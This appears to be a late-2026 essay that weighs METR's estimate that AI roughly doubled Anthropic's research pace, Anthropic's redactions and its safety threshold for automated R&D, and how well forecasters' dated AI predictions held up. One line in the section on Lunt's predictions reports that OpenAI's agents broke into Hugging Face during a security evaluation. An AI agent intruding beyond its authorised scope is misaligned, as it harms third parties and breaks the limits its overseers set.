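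The result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had estimated an acceleration of 1.7x, and METR's figure is higher because it added newer models. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate before or after it. The internal models make that reading hard to maintain, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can test them.

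METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much else on trust. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on hidden evidence. It also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers disagreed about it.

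Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress. METR's independence reduces this problem but can't make up for the missing data.

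The estimate was much higher than some specialists had expected. As thezvi recalls, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier within a week of METR's report.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and stressed that this was very uncertain. The percentage applies only to progress above the 1x baseline. If the pace is 1.9x, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that gives an AI-driven pace of 1.72x, close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues use. If the true pace were 1.3x and AI caused half of the extra, the AI-driven pace would be 1.15x. If the true pace were 3x and AI caused 80% of the extra, the AI-driven pace would be 2.6x.

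METR, which had Anthropic's records, was confident that faster growth in the company's training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR would ordinarily expect large accelerations to be rare, because progress relies heavily on growth in compute and new ideas get harder to find. Doubling the overall pace without faster growth in training compute requires a very large increase in something else.

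The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano propose spending as the main cause of the acceleration. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it, though they did not establish how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding, because a company can spend more on experiments, staff and training data without increasing its training compute any faster.

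The two explanations may also overlap. When a laboratory spends heavily on chips to run research agents, the resulting progress can be attributed to spending in an analysis of inputs and to AI under METR's question. Both would be correct, but they would lead to different forecasts. Progress that depends on ever larger budgets will slow when the budgets stop growing, even if AI does most of the research.

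Research methods can also improve suddenly without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, before agents could do much research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. METR similarly judges that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

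METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, so nearly all of it comes after the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found. If Anthropic had kept up with the best models, its recent pace would be about twice an already fast rate. But Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to the company catching up with the leaders, and METR lists an unusually slow early period among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

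OpenAI's figures suggest that the acceleration was smaller elsewhere. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts growth in OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate for the best models is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, even though its researchers use agents heavily. The comparison is rough because the two indices cover different models and the periods overlap. Still, the result is closer to METR's 1.4x than to its 1.9x, and it is a reason not to apply Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry.

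Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

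Even a true labor uplift of 12x would be compatible with METR's result. In the earlier table, it produces an overall pace of 2.2x if a is 0.5 and 1.6x if a is 0.3. The employees and METR could therefore both be right, but the polls can't show this, because a much smaller uplift would also fit METR's result if research depended more on labor.

METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. However, the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so a company could double its progress on those while improving much more slowly at judging which experiment to run.

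### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a reason to measure acceleration because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the baseline pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this threshold in detail. Doubling the pace means the company makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at baseline. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. To meet the threshold, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

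The threshold applies to the overall pace, so AI doesn't have to cause the whole doubling. METR estimated that AI alone had raised the pace by about 1.7x or 1.8x, and that the overall pace was about 2x. Ajeya Cotra, reading METR's report alongside the policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had not publicly claimed a doubling. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than 2x, and in September the document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5x. The private version of the August report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private report's central estimate was just below 2x, and that the report noted this was more likely too high than too low but that an overall acceleration above 2x seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of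 1.97x.

METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking it had not. The measurement was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the phrase "less than a factor of 2" made the margin seem larger.

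On 9 November, Anthropic stated that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. According to a stock-market filing the next day, the company had determined that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expected doublings makes sense, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is over. But the determination adds little evidence about what had happened by November, because it depends partly on forecasts that Anthropic has not published.

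### Short tasks and a faster pace

Naam bases his critique on data about the tasks agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI published success rates by task length in September and expanded them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. Naam derived his 80% horizons of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI from these data. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools.

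Naam compared these figures with the horizons predicted from the companies' benchmark scores. The predicted horizons were 41 times as long at Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times as long at OpenAI (roughly nine hours). He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied.

Part of the gap may arise because METR uses the times of skilled newcomers. If OpenAI and Google instead estimated how long their own experts would take, that could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about three or four unexplained. Naam acknowledges the difference between newcomers and experts but considers it too small to explain what he found. The rest of the gap plausibly comes from unclear goals, company-specific systems and other difficulties that benchmarks leave out.

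The success rate also matters a lot. METR's horizon formula can convert OpenAI's published success rates into rough horizons, assuming that tasks typically take three hours in one of OpenAI's two groups and six hours in the other.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
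| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

This calculation is crude: it uses two points per month, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond the data. Even so, the October result is close to Naam's 16 minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, which suggests why two people could look at the same company and disagree about its progress.

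An agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes can still speed up research considerably if researchers can check its work quickly. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was accelerating their work mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously.

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, while Naam estimated how much OpenAI's and Google's agents can do without help, so his figures don't refute METR's estimate of a doubled pace. They do count against forecasts that infer from benchmark horizons that agents can soon run research projects alone, because the agents would need to work reliably for days or months without correction. Naam fairly criticizes Anthropic for not publishing comparable success rates on its own research tasks. Those rates would show whether its larger acceleration came from more dependable agents.

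### Whether the loop sustains itself

Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the added difficulty of the next one slows it down.

Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability makes research 1.8 times as fast, but each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the last doubling took 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5/1.8, or 10 months, and the two after that take 8.3 and 6.9 months. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research as the last, the next three take 13.3, 14.8 and 16.5 months. The speedup from each doubling is the same in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

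In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models AI's effect on AI research to examine whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Measuring how much AI helps now is not enough to answer this, because the answer also depends on how quickly research gets harder and how far a shortage of chips limits the benefit of extra AI labor.

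One year of faster progress at Anthropic isn't enough to show whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is strong. The share of research that Claude led there rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. A change that rapid would speed up research even if the feedback were weak, but the boost would level off once AI had taken over the work it could do. Better evidence of strong feedback would be progress that kept accelerating over several generations of models while spending on chips and staff grew no faster than before.

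METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted much of the underlying analysis. The lack of an obvious obstacle makes further acceleration more likely, but nobody has yet shown that the acceleration sustains itself.

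The forecast of self-improving systems by 2030 has probably already come true on the weak reading. AI systems do part of the work of making their successors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's report is good evidence that they measurably speed up that work at Anthropic. Some doubt remains because METR's estimate of the speedup falls as low as 1.1x under some analysis choices, and the evidence that would best separate AI's contribution from other causes is mostly secret.

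The strong reading, in which AI does most of the work and chooses what to try, had not come true by the end of November 2026. People still supplied most of the central ideas at OpenAI and set its research priorities. Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its research staff at a competitive cost. Dario Amodei wrote in a 30 November essay that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes the essay as largely self-serving. Amodei also announced in it that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic had finished training three internal models between July and October. At that rate, the wait would take up a substantial part of the time between models, though researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

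## Dated predictions by company leaders and commentators

In *Reflections*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he gave no date. His next sentence mentioned 2025 and was about agents. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025), published in January 2025, credited him with a forecast he had not made.

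To avoid such distortions, the table grades the speaker's own words where possible. Text without quotation marks is a paraphrase. The entries for Elon Musk and for Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, rely on a secondary list, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*. A prediction comes true on the weak reading if some systems, teams or companies fit the description by the deadline, and on the strong reading if it holds for most of the work or most of the industry by then. The table covers outcomes through the end of November 2026.

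| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 and 2024 | "Vastly smarter" AI within five years; AI smarter than any human in 2025 | 2025 | No such system | Missed | Missed |
| Benioff, 2024 | A billion agents | Passed by August 2026 | Goal not reached | Missed | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Coding agents in wide use, few others | Met | Missed |
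| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | Agents far from reliable, except perhaps in narrow uses | End of 2025 | True of most office work | Held | Doubtful for programming |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Some teams at Anthropic, about half of its code overall | Met by some teams | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | 70–90% at Anthropic in January 2026 | Met by some engineers | Missed |
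| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Mid-2027, read generously | Not yet | Open, unlikely | Open, unlikely |
| Eric Schmidt, April 2025 | Most programmers replaced in a year, AGI in three to five, superintelligence in about six | April 2026 for the first stage | Programmers still at work | First stage arguable | First stage missed |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Some original results from agents | Met | Not met so far |
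| Taylor Lunt, 2025 | No meaningful self-improvement, and many other claims | End of 2027 | Mixed so far | Open | Open |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | "Decade of the Agent" | About 2035 | Too early | Open | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An AI research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI declared success | Met, by its own measurements | Not shown |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Too early | Open | Open |
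| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people: about 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | 2027 and 2028 | Too early | Open | Open |

### Agents in the workforce

Altman thought the first agents might join the workforce in 2025 "and materially change the output of companies", though people quote the second part less often. A few examples were enough to fulfill the first part, and there were some in programming. Anthropic, which sells a lot of coding help, grew its revenue about tenfold that year, to $9 billion or $10 billion, according to Amodei in Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*.

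The second half is harder to defend. In the same interview, Amodei guessed that coding models were making an AI company about 15–20% more productive overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, a level he said "doesn't register". If the effect was that small at a company that builds coding agents and uses them all day, agents probably changed the output of ordinary companies very little in 2025.

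A year after Altman's post, the computer scientist Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of the predicted changes had happened. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had said that ChatGPT would start filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, but Newport describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. He grants that coding agents worked but says nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of work. This is a good case against the strong reading of Altman's post, but not against the weak one, because Altman wrote only that the *first* agents *may* arrive.

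Benioff made a bolder claim early in 2025, that agents would soon start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. He had also set a goal of a billion agents, which Keenable counts as a miss based only on the number and date. A count of agents would have meant little anyway, since a company can run a thousand copies of one program and call each an agent.

### Ninety percent of the code

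In a much-debated prediction on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought the world was three to six months from AI "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build, make the overall design choices and judge whether a design was secure (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

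He didn't say whose code he meant. That week Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's code, and its photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month claim. On that reading, the prediction failed badly. Ten months later, Fortune (2026) put the share of code written by AI at about 20% to 40% in most businesses outside Anthropic. A second January article in Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of American programmers' Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries.

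Even on the charitable reading that Amodei meant only code at Anthropic, his prediction had not come true by its deadline. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In an interview with Benioff the following month, he called his prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said "on many teams" when Benioff asked whether he meant all of it. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half the code Anthropic merged into its shared software, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every throwaway script would bring AI's share across the company closer to 90%. He based this partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders can't check it.

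In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code, while Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, said that AI wrote all of his. The official figure for May was "more than 80%" of merged code, so it was still unclear, fourteen months after the prediction, whether the company had reached 90%.

Greenblatt interpreted Amodei's "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42 for the miss. He thought he had gained a little over one bit against Amodei, meaning that he would have given the actual outcome somewhat more than twice the probability Amodei did. But he worked this out afterward and had not published a number of his own. Since his interpretation gives a miss a 35% chance, even someone certain of it could have gained only 1.5 bits.

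Even if AI does write 90% of the code, output may rise only modestly. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, as before, and AI adds 900. AI's share is 90%, but if each of its lines is worth a twentieth as much as one of the engineer's, output has risen by only 45%. Greenblatt expected a gain of less than 2x at a 90% share because AI makes low-value code very easy to produce. One of his readers objected that engineers are still responsible for what they merge, so such a small gain would mean that Anthropic had lowered its standards a lot. That objection has some force for merged code, but very little for scripts that run once.

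Patel raised the same problem with Amodei, pointing out that compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, already write all the instructions a computer runs. Amodei agreed and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He listed progressively harder ones: all the lines, 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, all of today's tasks, and finally 90% less demand for engineers. He expected AI to manage coding from start to finish within one or two years, between early 2027 and early 2028. This would be a much better prediction to grade if he settled on a definition before the results came in.

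Greenblatt was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit that his March 2025 prediction had missed than by the miss itself. In early 2026, Amodei was still saying that the prediction had come true "at least at some places". That is true, but very few people who heard the prediction when he made it would have thought he was claiming only that.

### AGI by a named year

Musk's predictions are easier to judge. He predicted AI vastly smarter than people by 2025, and later AI smarter than any human in that year, but neither existed by then. In early 2026 Amodei, who has good reason to be impressed by his own company's models, told Patel that he did not believe "we're basically at AGI". The other four Musk statements on Keenable's list concern self-driving cars, from a coast-to-coast drive in 2017 to a million robotaxis in 2020. Musk's dates for AI deserve less weight because he has so often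 been early about self-driving cars, though these depend on regulators and hardware in ways that a language model doesn't.

In April 2025 Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave a forecast in three stages, which he called the San Francisco consensus and presented as the view of people in the industry. AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, reach general intelligence in three to five years and exceed all of humanity combined in about six. The first stage was roughly right about who would type the code inside Anthropic, but wrong about jobs, since companies everywhere still employed programmers in April 2026. The later stages are not due until 2028 at the earliest. The failure of the first is only weak evidence against them, because AI could reach general intelligence on time even if employers kept their programmers in 2026.

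### Novel insights and the research intern

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June, that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 "will likely" bring systems able to find novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world. The first statement described what he thought had already happened, so only the other two are forecasts, and he was less confident about the second. The commentator Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought this a bold prediction apart from the "may" and the undefined terms.

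The 2026 prediction depends on what counts as a "novel insight." Under a lenient definition, an AI system had produced one before he wrote. That spring, a paper generated by Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 had cleared the review threshold for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The company then withdrew the paper, as agreed beforehand.

A better example came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However,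 people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Altman's prediction holds on the weak reading, but a strong reading requires AI to supply most of the new ideas. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's models.

According to the AI Prophecy Index (2025), an online ledger of AI forecasts, Altman committed OpenAI in October 2025 to an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. The intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the dates internal goals and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

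On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

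That last figure doesn't refute the claim, because human interns need help too. The length of the tasks is a bigger problem. A month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and tasks of a few days are several times longer. The company may have meant a narrower set of tasks, on which its agents do better. But it wrote the definition, ran the measurements and announced the result within the deadline it had set. An outside judge would probably accept that the agents can now do some research tasks that take a few days, but would want to see a success rate before agreeing that OpenAI has an intern.

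The 2028 goal goes much further, and Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has given probabilities for something close to it. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, to an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his forecasts imply a 43% chance of success in 2028 if it hasn't happened by then (30 of the remaining 70 points). These are the only figures in the table that can be used directly to calculate a Brier score. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, his two forecasts will score 0.09 and 0.36.

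### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Greenblatt found several versions of Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei gave another at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, the same month Anthropic sent its submission to the White House. He said, with 70 or 80 percent confidence, that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two, three or maybe four years, which means between March 2027 and March 2029. Most of that range is later than the company's date.

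He told Patel in early 2026 that he was about 90% sure of a "country of geniuses" within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. The window still ended around early 2029, but he now sounded less sure of it. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if his original date was off by a year or two. Quoting only "late 2026 or early 2027" therefore makes him sound more certain than he usually was.

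Greenblatt's July 2027 cut-off has not passed, but most of the dates he set for signs in 2026 have. The signs are what he would expect to see if Anthropic was right, measured on randomly chosen engineering tasks inside an AI company. By March, Redwood Research would expect AI to complete most tasks that take an engineer a day, while people wrote very little code by hand. By June it would complete most two-week tasks, and would usually succeed at jobs like writing production-ready software to run the DeepSeek V3 model on Amazon's chips. By September it would finish most tasks that take many months and, with a little management, do the job of a junior research engineer. In October or November it would usually complete enormous projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language in C. AI would fully automate research engineering in December and all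 AI research in February 2027.

The results were uneven. People at Anthropic had largely stopped writing code by hand by the spring. Greenblatt's own trials of huge, easily checked projects also went far better than he had expected, months ahead of the autumn date. Ordinary tasks went much worse. In October, OpenAI's score of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours fell short of the milestone for March, though OpenAI is a different company and chose its tasks differently. At the end of November, Anthropic still did not consider its best model close to replacing its research staff.

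Forecasts of how much AI would speed up work are harder to judge. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported about four times as much output as without AI. Anthropic believes the real gain was somewhat lower, but even a twofold gain would have exceeded both the fast timeline's 1.8x for that month and the 1.75x that Greenblatt expected by December. So Greenblatt probably underestimated how much AI would help engineers in 2026, and was closer to right about how much it could do alone.

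He had reasons to doubt the date that didn't depend on these signs. He thought making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He also expected AI to reach the point of doing almost everything an engineer does, then take a year or more to learn the rest. And he thought breakthroughs large enough to beat the trend came about once a decade. The counterargument he took most seriously was that AI had gone from barely being able to do software engineering as an agent to doing it decently in eighteen months, so it might well learn the rest in another eighteen. That period ends around May 2027. As of late 2026, the prediction is still open but will probably fail.

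Amodei has one clear success with a three-year forecast. In 2023 he told Patel to expect systems that would be hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks this came true but found it unsatisfying, because he had assumed such a system would also automate large parts of office work.

### The skeptics

Skeptics' record is also mixed. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, predicted at the start of 2025 that the year would not bring AGI, and that agents would get endless hype but remain far from reliable outside very narrow uses. Both claims held up for 2025. But the exception for narrow uses made his prediction about agents easier to meet, just as "may" did for Altman's, because the exception can cover programming, the largest use of agents so far.

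Marcus also told Newport that the language models behind these agents would never deliver what companies had promised. Because this prediction has no deadline, events could disprove it but not confirm it. The progress of coding agents in 2026 is evidence against it in coding, but the question remains open in other fields.

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry was overpredicting and suggested calling this the decade of the agent rather than the year of the agent. His view fits the evidence well so far, since agents in 2026 were useful but still not dependable colleagues. But it would also have fitted much slower progress that year, so testing it would require knowing what he expected agents to be unable to do in, say, 2028.

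In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) recorded about twenty predictions for the end of 2027 so that he couldn't later claim credit for predictions he hadn't made. Lunt, a programmer, thought the timeline in AI 2027 was far too fast. He argued that language models do "shallow" thinking well and "deep" thinking badly, where deep thinking means the unconscious search for new connections behind a good joke or a scientific idea. He attributed this to their design, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers for each word. He compared a model to a person whose memory of a problem disappears every ten seconds, leaving only the words written so far. This comparison is exaggerated, because a model also stores intermediate results for the earlier words.

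Some of his claims are doing well. AI research is not fully automated, people still speak of superintelligence as something in the future, and agents stay on well-specified tasks for much longer than they used to. Others are in trouble:

- He expected broad agreement that language models were plateauing. By late 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's were improving about twice as fast as before.
- He expected AI not to be meaningfully self-improving. The weak reading of self-improvement has probably come true already, so a lot depends on "meaningfully".
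- He expected AI not to outperform most AI researchers or coders. In a test where models speed up the code that trains a small AI, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x, and Anthropic says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. This is one narrow task, and researchers still choose directions better than models do.
- He expected nothing particularly scary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, as METR's August report describes. Some people would call that scary.

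Only Lunt can settle one of his claims, that AI would improve his own productivity as a programmer by less than 25%. In several others, he predicts that something dramatic from AI 2027 won't happen, such as a president seriously discussing nationalizing AI. Most dramatic events don't happen in any given two years, so he can get a good number of these right without understanding anything about AI. He also gave no probabilities, so readers can't weigh his near-certain claims against the risky ones.

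### A series with a score

The State of AI Report avoids some of these faults. Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, publishes it every year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each edition also grades the previous edition's predictions. Through the 2026 edition, the report had counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions. Its hit rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

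With 69 predictions, chance alone could move the observed hit rate about 12 points above or below a true rate of 48%. Counting every partial hit as a hit would raise the rate from 48% to 67%. Partial hits also became more common, accounting for only eight of the first 59 predictions but five of the ten made in 2025. Two of those ten were clear hits.

One of those five shows a problem with the method. State of AI Report had predicted that opposition to data centers would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. *The Calls We Got Right* explains that this was graded partial because the November results were not in when the new edition came out. The report should have left the prediction open for a few weeks.

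The authors count 33 of their 69 predictions as correct, a hit rate of 48%, and say that most of the predictions concern unlikely events. That may be true, but they attach no probabilities to the events, so readers can't tell how much skill the hit rate shows. If each event had a 20% chance, a forecaster with no skill would expect about 14 hits, and 33 would be outstanding. If each had a 45% chance, the same forecaster would expect about 31.

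The scores suggest that accuracy varied by topic. For the 2018 to 2024 editions, with half credit, predictions about what companies would build and adopt scored 75%, those about research 63%, hardware 44%, and geopolitics and investment 38% each. Geopolitics and investment have only four predictions each, so changing one from wrong to right would raise either score by 25 points. The table also leaves out two of the 59 predictions graded by then.

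The authors found that their missed predictions were usually wrong about timing more than direction. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss, though spending later passed that level. They also got some difficult predictions right. For example, in 2024 they predicted that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did so within about three months.

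The forecasters publish a reason for each verdict and say they never edit the original wording. This lets readers dispute a grade and makes the series more trustworthy than most. But they choose what to predict and grade their own predictions, and an investment firm gains from looking perceptive about AI. Because the predictions have one-year deadlines, the series can't show whether anyone can forecast 2030.

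### Why quotations don't add up to a track record

The State of AI Report grades every prediction it makes, but collections of famous quotations don't draw on a complete list. Keenable's page includes only missed predictions, 44 of them, made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. The page on the State of AI Report's best calls lists ten hits and one partial hit. Because both pages chose predictions by their outcome, neither gives a hit rate for AI forecasting.

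Keenable also observes that only two of its 44 statements were too pessimistic. This is weaker evidence that AI forecasters are too optimistic than it appears, because the list covers deadlines that passed without the event. Someone who says a milestone is 30 years away and sees it arrive in ten hasn't missed such a deadline.

Predictions come due at different times, which creates a similar bias. By late 2026, most of those with very short deadlines had failed or succeeded, while Karpathy's could not be confirmed until about 2035. A table made today is therefore least favorable to the boldest optimists, but if an automated researcher arrives in 2028, a table made then will make the skeptics look wrong.

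The statements are also not independent. Eight of the fourteen in the table come from OpenAI, Anthropic or their leaders, who see the same internal results and raise money based on their forecasts. They know more than outsiders about the next model, but outsiders can't tell from the quotations whether an early date reflects that knowledge or salesmanship.

The speakers were mostly answering different questions. Altman wrote about agents joining the workforce, Amodei about lines of code, and Lunt about whether models can write a good joke. To find out who forecasts AI better, someone would have to ask them all the same questions, request probabilities, and keep the answers of those who turn out to be wrong.

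## Two scenarios written before 2025: What 2026 Looks Like and Situational Awareness

A long scenario contains dozens of connected claims, so readers can grade the whole list instead of a few famous sentences. Two detailed scenarios are now old enough to grade. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024.

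### A future history, one year at a time

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote down what he expected to happen in 2022, then wrote 2023 as if those events had happened, and continued this way to 2026. Most stories, he pointed out, are written to reach an ending chosen in advance. Working forward instead forced him to ask what would plausibly come next. Several times he found his answer implausible but couldn't think of a better one, and he fully expected events to diverge quickly from the story.

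The table shows grades for sixteen of Kokotajlo's claims. Most of the outcomes come from two retrospectives. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded every prediction for 2022 to 2024. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) is an interview in which Kokotajlo goes through the essay himself.

| Year | Claim | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic, and some people pay for them | ChatGPT launched in November 2022 | Hit |
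| 2022 | Programmers begin linking prompts into "bureaucracies" that can search the web or shop | Agent frameworks work much like this | Hit, though hard to date |
| 2022 | "The hype is building" | No agreed measure | Too vague |
| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn it back in about a year | Costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year | Hit |
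| 2024 | No substantially bigger models; the largest training run takes about 5 × 10^25 operations | Graders disagree | Disputed |
| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Use kept growing, to billions of people by 2026 on Kokotajlo's count | Miss |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse, and most new factories ran late | Miss |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | American controls began in late 2022 | Hit |
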